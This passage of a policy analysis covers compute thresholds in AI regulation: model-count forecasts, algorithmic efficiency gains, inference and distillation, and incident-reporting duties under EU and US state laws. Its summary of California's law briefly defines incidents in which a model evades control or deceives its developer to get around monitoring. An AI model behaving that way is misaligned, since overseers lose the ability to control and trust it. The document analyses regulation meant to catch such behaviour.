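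A hypothetical example shows why the count rises so quickly. Suppose the world's AI chips perform 10^28 operations in a year and 40% of these, or 4 × 10^27, go into training. Half of the training compute goes to very large models of 5 × 10^26 FLOP each, so there are four of them. The other half goes to models of 4 × 10^25 FLOP each, so there are 50. In total, 54 new models exceed 10^25 FLOP and four exceed 10^26. If the total compute and the size of every model then grow fivefold, there are still four very large models and 50 smaller ones, but the smaller ones now take 2 × 10^26 FLOP each, so all 54 exceed 10^26.

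With real inputs, the April forecast gives 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP, with a median of 81. The number of new models above each threshold grows every year. A relative threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture a median of only 14 to 16 models a year.

Much of that stability comes from the method. In the invented example, four models are within a factor of ten of the largest in both years because the mix of sizes does not change. If many more companies could afford to train close to the record, a relative threshold would also cover more models. In Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030, the number of notable models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute is 3 a year in the lowest scenario, 11 in the middle one and 56 in the highest.

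For its projection, Epoch AI first estimates the size of the largest training run by multiplying what a developer might spend on hardware by the computing speed each dollar buys and by the length of the run. It also extrapolates the number of notable models released each year. It then assigns each model a size relative to the largest run, using the pattern from 2010 to 2024, and counts how many exceed a threshold. The scenarios differ in how much developers invest, how many notable models they release and how many of those are close in size to the largest run.

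| Epoch AI's scenario | Cost of largest computing cluster, 2030 | Notable models released in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by start of 2027 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | about 80 | 528 |

In the median scenario, about 10 models have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, and 80 by the start of 2028. A threshold of 10^27 FLOP would delay this growth by only about a year, and more than 100 models would exceed it by 2030.

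The two forecasts draw on the same database but count different things. Epoch AI counts only models that it would list as notable and whose compute somebody can estimate. It counts a base model and its later versions once, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it, are one model. The April forecast counts however many models the world's training compute could train. Epoch AI's median reaches 80 models above 10^26 about a year before the April forecast does, even though its narrower definition should give a lower number. The gap must come from other assumptions, such as how fast the largest runs grow or how developers divide their compute.

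Both figures may be too low for the EU threshold. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable and had a specific compute estimate. The database misses more models the further they are from the frontier, and by 2028 a model trained with 10^25 FLOP will be far behind the frontier. The criteria for notable models and the relevant laws also change, and Epoch AI does not model how regulation might affect the numbers. For example, a developer could stop a training run at 9 × 10^25 FLOP to avoid the American duties.

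### The forecasts against the record

Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and mid-2025, developers released about 14 models a year above 10^25 FLOP, based on Epoch AI's count of 33. To reach the April forecast's median of 165 by the end of 2028, they would have to add about 38 a year. Even reaching 103, the bottom of the forecast's range, would take 20 a year. Bertuzzi's April 2026 report that tens more were on the way is not a count, but it suggests that the pace has picked up.

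Far fewer models are publicly known to have used more than 10^26 FLOP in training than Epoch AI projected. The mid-2025 list has two, and xAI's Grok 4 is a third. Epoch AI's median projection was about 10 by the start of 2026 and 30 a year later. In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary of key findings still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. If the compute used in the largest known run had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP within a year of Grok 4.

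Developers may have chosen to do fewer giant runs. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that big companies have put a lot of compute into experiments to find better training methods before they commit to a long run. xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it much better than smaller rivals.

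Alternatively, the runs may have taken place without outsiders being able to see them. The companies had enough chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a tenth of them could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 17 days. Because the companies have so much capacity and disclose so little, the three known models are better treated as a minimum than as evidence that the projection was wrong.

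The number of notable models has also grown more slowly than the projection assumes. The projection's median scenario has the total rising 18% a year, but Stanford HAI found slightly fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. Some of the gap may close later, because a model can take years to collect the citations that make it notable.

Epoch AI tested a simpler version of its method on past data. Using only data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models in 2024 at four high compute levels and was off by five models on average. With data up to 2019, it was off by 8.5. These errors are small relative to a forecast of 200 models but large relative to the 14 a year that had been crossing 10^25. Epoch AI also extrapolated the growth in training compute directly in this test, so the test does little to check the assumptions about investment.

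Epoch AI has not forecast the number of developers and leaves that to later work. If the same 12 developers produced the April median of 165 models, each would have about 14. If the average instead stayed at just under three models per developer, there would be 60 developers, most of them new to the regulator.

### Measuring coverage

Coverage also depends on what a threshold misses. Suppose there are 60 developers and 200 general-purpose models, and 20 of the models are dangerous, meaning they could cause the serious harms a law is aimed at. A threshold catches 50 models from 12 developers, including 15 of the 20 dangerous ones.

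| Measure | How to calculate it | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught | dangerous models above the threshold ÷ all dangerous models | 15 ÷ 20 = 75% |
| Harmless models among those caught | harmless models above the threshold ÷ all models above it | 35 ÷ 50 = 70% |
| Developers covered | developers with a model above the threshold ÷ all developers | 12 ÷ 60 = 20% |
| Compute covered | computing power that covered developers use ÷ world total | depends on their size |

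Raising the threshold usually lowers the share of covered models that are harmless, but it also lowers the share of dangerous models that are covered. If a higher threshold covered 25 models, 12 of them dangerous, the harmless share would fall to 52%, but the law would cover only 60% of the dangerous models. Covering a harmless model mostly wastes work, while a dangerous model below the threshold is not examined further.

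Nobody can currently measure what share of dangerous models the threshold covers, because that would require testing models below it, and regulators have little reason to examine models that the law exempts. They could test a random sample. Epoch AI's figures imply that there were roughly 290 known models between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025. If regulators ran reliable tests on 100 of these, chosen at random, and found nothing dangerous, they could be 95% confident that at most six of the 290 were dangerous. Six might still be a lot compared with the number of dangerous models above the threshold.

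The share of harmless models among those the thresholds cover is easier to estimate, because developers already have to test these models and regulators can read the results. Successful challenges to the EU's presumption of systemic risk will be weaker evidence of harmlessness, because a model can be less capable than the most advanced ones and still be dangerous.

The 12 developers on Epoch AI's list are a tiny fraction of all companies that train AI models, but perhaps most of those that could train a record-breaking one. The European Commission has better information from developers' notifications, and it says that most of the relevant providers have signed the EU's code of practice. Its public explanation of the system doesn't include the number of models or companies. If it published both, outsiders could compare them with Epoch AI's list and look into any model that appeared only on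 Epoch AI's.

Outsiders can estimate the share of compute best. By Epoch AI's median estimates, five developers together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence lab and SpaceXAI, which now includes xAI. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million, so the five account for about 36%. Their share is 25% using the low ends of Epoch AI's intervals and 51% using the high ends. Epoch AI separately judged that their combined share was probably under half.

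This 36% is the share of computing power held by companies that the thresholds reach, but the thresholds count much less of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve users. Most of its research and development spending in 2024 went into experiments, not the final training runs that produced its models. A law that counts only the compute used to train a finished model therefore covers a small part of what even a fully covered developer does with its chips.

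The number of models a rule covers can also differ from the number whose developers comply with it. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models, including those below the systemic-risk threshold, to publish a summary of their training data. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* counted 39 published summaries and 20 missing ones. If those are all the summaries due, developers had published 66% of them. The total depends on what counts as a separate model. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the AI Accountability Lab could not tell whether Sol needed its own, because that depends on whether OpenAI built it from Luna.

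## Why a fixed amount of compute buys more capability each year

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, such as choosing better training data, changing the network's design and adjusting the training process. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. Researchers usually measure its growth by how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls. Because a compute threshold is a fixed number, models just below it become more capable each year.

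### The erosion formula

Suppose a capability takes C₀ FLOP to train today and efficiency improves by a factor g each year. After t years, the same capability takes

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

At g = 3, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP to train takes 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 10^25 after about 2.1 years. The required compute has then fallen from the American state threshold to the EU's. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a training job that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later.

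The factor of 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues on language model pre-training from 2012 to 2023. The estimate was always imprecise, and with updated data its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 64, according to Ho's February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

### Estimates since 2024

Newer estimates range from 1.57 to 60 times a year, mainly because researchers have counted different things as progress and studied models of very different sizes.

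The lowest figures come from experiments on small models. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using combinations of typical designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, with at most 10^19 FLOP per run. Efficiency improved by a factor of 1.57 a year. Over the whole period, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold and better designs 3.7-fold. Patel and Han warn that their runs were too small to show gains that appear mainly in large models, and they did not test synthetic data or reinforcement learning.

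Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that the compute saved by better algorithms depends heavily on the scale of training. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 8 times less compute than the older LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, but 29 times less to reach a higher one. They extended this pattern to the training budgets of 2023, added other improvements, and estimated that efficiency had grown about 2.1 times a year since 2012. Most of that growth came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, both of which help more at larger scale. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest model had 29 million parameters. If it holds, developers with the most compute have gained the most from better algorithms.

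Other researchers work from models that companies have released. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. It uses families of Llama models, which share a training recipe but differ in size, to estimate how much extra compute raises capability. It attributes the remaining improvement at the frontier to better methods, and its central estimate is that they make a given amount of compute 6 times as effective each year. The estimate depends heavily on the model family used, and is 4 times with Llama 2 but 20 times with Llama 3.1.

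The highest estimates are for matching a capability that some model already has. Aaron Scher, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), identified the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute so far. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI.) Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median capability level, and 60-fold in an average weighted by Scher's judgement. These figures include gains from training after the main run. They also rest on few models, and annual rates calculated from so little data can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute, which would be a 244-million-fold improvement over a year.

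The choice of developers can account for much of the gap between a 6-fold and a 60-fold annual fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 models and tracked the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. That compute fell 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Spread over the 26 months from January 2023 to the end of the data, those declines are about 6-fold and 60-fold a year.

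Ho's best guess in 2026 was that algorithmic progress, including post-training, was 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about 4x a year from Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic.

| Estimate | Improvement per year | Time for 10^26 FLOP to fall to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | 5.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 3.1 years |
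| The 2024 estimate | 3 | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1.3 years |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 10 | 1 year |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 7 months |

A regulator who worries about a known danger needs the catch-up rate to estimate how soon other developers could reproduce the ability with less compute. This rate also has the noisiest data. Benchmarks probably inflate it, because developers can tune models to well-known tests. A rate of 3 to 10 times a year seems a reasonable working assumption. At that rate, an ability that now requires compute at a fixed threshold would require only a tenth as much in one to two years.

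The formula also assumes that g is constant, which may stop being true now that AI systems do part of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether AI research could keep accelerating without more chips or staff. Research kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli explicitly does not treat that share as a probability. The rate of efficiency progress caused more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined.

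### Inference, distillation and reinforcement learning

Three other trends weaken the link between a model's training compute and what it can do. Developers use more compute when the model runs, train small models on the outputs of large ones, and do more reinforcement learning after the main training run.

A model can often do better on a hard problem if it reasons for longer or makes several attempts. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) shows a result from ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, where the gains had not levelled off after a 10,000-fold increase in compute. Many techniques do level off, which Ord considers the main limit on the trend. Cost is another limit, because each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute again, both in experiments and in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025).

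Inference is getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, with better algorithms contributing a factor of about 3. Tadepalli pooled four estimates of efficiency growth and got a factor of about 2.5. An amount of reasoning that only a large company can afford this year may fit a small company's budget in a few years.

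The EU and American thresholds do not count the compute used to serve customers. A model that runs for an hour on each question therefore counts the same as one that answers immediately, if both used the same training compute. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, warns that extended inference can raise models below the threshold to frontier level. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that inference might make up for a hundredfold difference in training compute, but offers this as an illustration, not a measurement.

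When a developer runs one model to train another, however, EU rules generally count that compute towards the new model's total. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* argues that the effects of inference scaling on governance depend crucially on whether models are run for this purpose.

Distillation can help a small model match a much larger one. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 86% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), while Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion parameters, scored 85.7%. The paper puts the larger model's training compute at nearly 60,000 times the smaller one's, but this figure seems to count only the distillation step and to omit the original training of both the small model and its teacher. The larger model has only 29 times as many parameters, so it would otherwise have needed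 about 2,000 times as much training data. The compute comparison is clearer for an older model, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took 3% as much compute to train, according to Epoch AI.

The EU does not count the teacher's training compute toward the student's legal total, and on a natural reading of their laws, neither do the American states. But distillation can only spread an ability that a larger model already has, and that model may well have been above the threshold.

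Reinforcement learning after the main training run can make the most capable models better. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 still scores 0.56 points higher on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, about as much as the frontier advances in a year. Epoch AI separately estimated that the first reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in pre-training compute.

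The thresholds in the EU and the American states count the compute used in post-training but not the capability it adds. If reinforcement learning uses a fifth as much compute as pre-training and improves the model as much as ten times the pre-training compute would, the total counted toward the thresholds rises by only 20%. Developers publish so little about post-training compute that Epoch AI could not estimate how fast the efficiency of this stage is improving.

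### Growing budgets and a fixed line

Growth in spending pushes more models over a fixed compute threshold, while growth in efficiency lets developers build capable models that stay under it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. With budgets this large, even a developer's routine models cross the threshold.

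The EU threshold shows both effects. At g = 3, training with 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 produces as much capability as training with 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP would have in December 2023, when negotiators agreed on the AI Act. GPT-4, one of the best models of that time, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The models now crossing the EU threshold are therefore far more capable than the ones lawmakers knew in 2023, and are ordinary only compared with today's best. A model trained with a fifth of the threshold compute would also outperform GPT-4, but its developer would have no systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designated the model.

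Raising the threshold would reduce the regulator's workload. The experts who studied the threshold for the Commission's research centre recommended 10^26, as Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes. Only two of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list would have remained above it. But a higher line also gives the regulator less time before a dangerous ability becomes available below it. If the ability first appears in a model trained with C₀ FLOP and the threshold is L, that time is

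t = log(C₀ / L) / log g

Take an ability that first appears at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the size of Grok 4:

| Threshold | Time at g = 3 | Time at g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.5 years | 8 months |

A higher threshold makes sense if society's defences can be ready in the shorter time it leaves, but a smaller workload for the regulator is not evidence that they will be. The problem is worse when the threshold rises with the largest training run. If the threshold rises fivefold a year while the compute needed for the ability falls threefold, the ratio between them grows 15-fold each year.

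Lowering the threshold closes the gap but brings in far more models. By Epoch AI's mid-2025 figures, a cut from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP would have raised the number of known models covered from 33 to at least 324. For a global limit on training, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes using broad capability tests to guide the change. When a model reaches a given score with less compute than earlier models needed, an expert panel would adjust the threshold. The tests are imprecise, so the paper recommends a large safety margin, but they would at least replace a guess about g with a measurement.

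Regulators cannot keep lowering compute thresholds indefinitely to match gains in algorithmic efficiency. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that compute governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. An A100 data-centre chip can perform at most about 10^22 operations in a year. A capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP would come within reach of one A100 after about eight years if efficiency triples each year (g = 3), or four years if it grows tenfold each year (g = 10). It could take much longer if, as Gundlach and colleagues found, algorithmic improvements help less at small scale.

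### Proposals to govern inference

A model's ability depends more on how much compute it can usefully spend on one hard task than on how much it uses across all its users. If lawmakers added the compute used to serve a model's users to its training compute, the total would be a poor measure of danger, because a harmless chatbot with enough users would exceed any limit.

Ord also expected serious problems with a combined total. He suggested, as a possible alternative, keeping the 10^26 FLOP threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. Developers could apply this rule with figures they already have. But reasoning training has become standard in frontier models. As it spreads to smaller models, the lower threshold would cover most new language models above 10^24 FLOP, and the regulator would have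 nearly the same workload as if lawmakers had lowered the threshold for all models.

Governments could instead supervise inference at the cloud companies and other firms that run models for customers. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari examined 20 methods to monitor, verify or restrict inference. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. A second rater checked the ratings for seven of the 20 methods, agreed with five and was slightly more cautious about the other two.

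Those ratings are about available technology and assume that the company running the model cooperates. Ansari judged none of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a technically advanced state that runs the models itself. Fine-tuning can also remove controls built into a model, although controls on the provider's platform may survive.

Even with a cooperative provider, inference is harder to supervise than training. Few customers want thousands of chips for weeks, so a cloud company can ask each of them who they are and what they plan to do. Inference consists of enormous numbers of small requests, many sent by software. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that supervising computing in general would be more intrusive than watching for large training runs, because the supervisor has to learn what customers are using the computing for. Checks at cloud companies also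 miss people who run a downloaded model on their own machines.

Capability tests are a more practical place to start. *The Price of Progress* recommends that evaluators publish the cost of running a benchmark and take it into account. A regulator could also ask for results at several levels of inference compute, for example $1, $100 and $10,000 per task. If the score is still rising at the highest level, the test has not reached the model's limit. Developers of covered models already run such tests, so the extra cost would be mostly computing. Regulators would learn more about the models they already oversee, but they would not discover any others.

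A rule that applies to companies could cover inference without measuring it. A proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, would apply frontier AI law to large developers instead of particular models or uses. A regulator could then ask how a company uses its chips, including for AI agents that work on the company's own research, regardless of how much compute went into training any one model. Such a rule would still not cover small companies that run other developers' models.

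Of these options, testing at several levels of compute and checking the identities of the largest inference customers look workable now. Verifying how an uncooperative company or government uses its chips doesn't currently look workable.

### When a first filter is enough

Defenders of thresholds can accept most of this. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats a threshold only as a trigger for closer scrutiny, as do Heim and Koessler, so compute can be a crude measure as long as the dangerous models are above the threshold. Ansari criticizes relying on thresholds alone but also considers them a useful first screen.

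Good evidence supports this defence at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance differences there to training compute. Clever methods helped most when smaller models were catching up with abilities that larger ones already had. A new ability is therefore likely to appear first in a model above a compute threshold, which gives regulators time to study it and warn the people it could harm.

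The defence fails if the capability is still dangerous when that time runs out, because the later tests do not cover models below the compute threshold. Only the EU can bring such a model under its rules by designating it, and someone has to notice the model first.

A compute threshold can also fail earlier if the most capable model is not one of the largest. GPT-5 had the highest score on Ho and colleagues' scale in late 2025. Its training compute is estimated at a fifth of Grok 4's, or about 10^26 FLOP. That is almost exactly the American threshold, and the public estimates are too rough to show which side GPT-5 is on.

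## What developers must report, and when

OpenAI knows whether GPT-5 is above the threshold. Reporting duties require developers to give the government facts like this, along with test results and accident reports. The first such duties for AI models in the United States were federal and lasted less than 15 months.

### The federal scheme of 2023 to 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Developers had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Companies also had to disclose the location and total computing power of any cluster in a single data centre with fast networking and a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. That threshold equals about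 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed, which could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days if they ran at full speed throughout.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to make the reports quarterly. A company would report any training run or cluster above the thresholds that was under way or planned for the next six months. The department would then send questions on topics such as red-teaming results and the security of the model's parameters, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The department expected at most about 15 companies to have to report. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the rule was final.

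Neither the EU AI Act nor the three state laws requires an equivalent of the cluster reports. With those reports, officials could have compared the companies able to train a very large model with the companies that had reported one.

### The duties now in law

Besides notifying the Commission of models that meet the threshold, EU providers must keep technical documentation on each model's design, training data, compute and energy use. For a systemic-risk model, the documentation must also describe how the provider tested it. The Commission sees the documentation only if it asks for it.

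The EU's AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Its definition of a serious incident includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives signatories two days to file an initial report if critical infrastructure is disrupted, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm. They must send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

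California relies more on publication. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risk. The framework covers ten topics, including how the developer recognises dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The developer must follow its framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

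A catastrophic risk, in this law, is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Four kinds of event count as a "critical safety incident", which a developer has to report:

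- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

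The New York State Senate's *S.8828* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, uses the same definitions as California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the final version follows California's. Law firms had disagreed about whether New York's law included a cost test, but the text has none. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk as "virtually identical" to the other two.

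| Place and trigger | Content | Deadline | Recipient | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: model meets or will meet 10^25 FLOP | Evidence that it meets the threshold | Two weeks | Commission | August 2025 |
| EU: serious incident | Facts and possible corrective measures | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025 |
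| California: release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Basic facts; large developers add risk assessments | On or before release | The public | January 2026 |
| California: critical safety incident | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
| California: large developer assesses risk from internal use | Summary of the assessment | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
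| New York: critical safety incident | Same four items as California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
| New York: large developer assesses risk from internal use | Summary of the assessment | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Same office | January 2027 |
| Illinois: critical safety incident | Report of the incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Act in effect January 2027 |
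| Illinois: large developer assesses risk from internal use | Summary of the assessment | Regularly | Emergency management agency | Act in effect January 2027 |

All three states shorten the incident deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In California and New York, developers send that report to whichever authority is appropriate for the emergency, such as the police.

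In early December 2026, only the EU's and California's duties were in force. The recipients listed for Illinois come from the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The Illinois start date is less clear than the table suggests, because Davis Wright Tremaine gave January 2028 as the start of the framework duty in a sentence that could be read as covering incident reports too.

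New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't extend the deadline by waiting to reach a conclusion. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, but the law sets no standard for how certain the developer must be.

A three-day deadline is much more useful than a 15-day one if an attack is still going on. But a developer will know less after three days, and neither state requires it to amend its first report, though both allow it. New York could get quick reports that leave out the cause. The EU's code avoids this by requiring updates and a final report.

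### How the duties grow with the developer

Suppose a start-up with $100 million in revenue begins training a model that will take more than 10^26 operations. California's law applies from that moment, so the company has to report critical safety incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. When it releases the model, it must publish a transparency report with seven items:

- the company's website
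- a way to contact the company
- the release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on use

None of these shows whether the model is dangerous.

If its revenue then exceeds $500 million, the company becomes a large developer in the following calendar year. It must publish a framework, add summaries of its risk assessments to its transparency reports and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also start sending summaries about internal use to the state. In the EU, the company would have had the full systemic-risk duties all along, because they don't depend on revenue.

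California's law sets civil penalties only for large developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it. New York's penalty clause has the same limit, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance.

California requires no transparency report for a model that its developer never releases. The state should still learn about the model if the developer is large, through the summaries of internal-use risk, but it may learn nothing about a small developer's model unless there is an incident. Large developers must summarise "any assessment" of internal-use risk, so the content depends on what the company chose to assess. The company's framework must describe how it assesses internal risks, but the law sets no minimum depth for those assessments.

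These duties add to officials' workload at different rates. The number of internal-use summaries grows with the number of large developers. If there were six, each filing quarterly, California would receive 24 summaries a year. The number of transparency reports grows with the number of releases, and the number of incident reports grows with how much the models do. Incident reports could increase fastest because the capacity to run agents is growing quickly.

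### What happens after a report arrives

In California, developers and members of the public submit reports through the same confidential online portal, which the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) describes on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The office must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public. It must restrict access to reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know.

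The law doesn't specify how the office should rank reports or when it should investigate, and it gives the office no express power to demand more detail. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 (lead author Scott Singer), lists the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It also recommends that the state ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

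The cost of triage depends on how many reports turn out to need an investigation. If N reports arrive, a first reading takes a hours, and a share p of them need a further b hours each, the total is

hours = N × (a + p × b)

Suppose the office receives 200 reports, spends half an hour on a first reading of each, and investigates ten serious cases for 40 hours each. It spends 100 hours reading and 400 investigating, or 500 in total. If lawmakers then widen the definition to include near misses, and ten times as many reports arrive with the same ten serious cases, the total rises to 1,400 hours, less than three times as much. If the number of serious cases also rose tenfold, the office would need 5,000 hours. Standard forms could reduce the reading time.

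This calculation assumes that officials can pick out the serious cases on a first reading. California and New York require only a "short and plain statement" of what happened, which may not be enough to tell a harmless fault from an early sign of something worse. An official who can't tell has to ask the developer for more detail and may not get it.

In California, the office or the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. This provision does not cover summaries of internal use. New York's office may send both incident reports and summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the state's attorney general.

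California might also not receive some reports, because it may accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own even if that standard doesn't require companies to report to the state. New York has a similar provision, but IRMI notes that companies using the federal route must send the state a copy at the same time. Without federal reporting or a sharing arrangement, one serious incident could lead to separate filings in California, New York, Illinois and the EU, and the four authorities would have to work out that the filings described the same event.

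The public sees little of what developers report, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and New York has a similar exemption. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, combined information each year about the incidents it has reviewed, starting in January 2027, so no official count of the state's first year of reports is due before then. New York's office must do the same from January 2028. If only a handful of companies have models above the threshold, anonymity will be hard to preserve, because a description detailed enough to be useful may also identify the developer.

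A detailed public account of how a model escaped its controls could help someone repeat it, and companies may be more candid if their incident reports stay secret. But secrecy also prevents researchers from checking whether officials responded well. A state could publish the number of reports, the broad type of each incident and how long each review took without revealing much sensitive detail.

### The developer's own word

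Almost everything in these filings comes from the developer, which calculates its own compute, decides what to assess, detects incidents and judges whether they must be reported. *Trust but Verify* explains that SB 53 relies on companies because they hold much of the relevant expertise. However, officials can't verify information that a company doesn't disclose.

California's narrow definition of an incident makes this problem worse, because three of its four categories require actual harm. If a thief copied a frontier model's parameters but nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would ordinarily have no duty to tell the state, even though the thief could misuse the model for years. A developer that signed the EU's code would have five days to report a serious breach of that kind.

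This gap resulted partly from bargaining over the bill. The California State Assembly's analysis lists late amendments that limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm" and made assessments of internal use confidential. Harm spread over many small cases can also go unreported, because the definition of catastrophic risk requires a single large incident. Critics quoted by the news organisation CalMatters (2025) object that the definition leaves out disinformation and discrimination.

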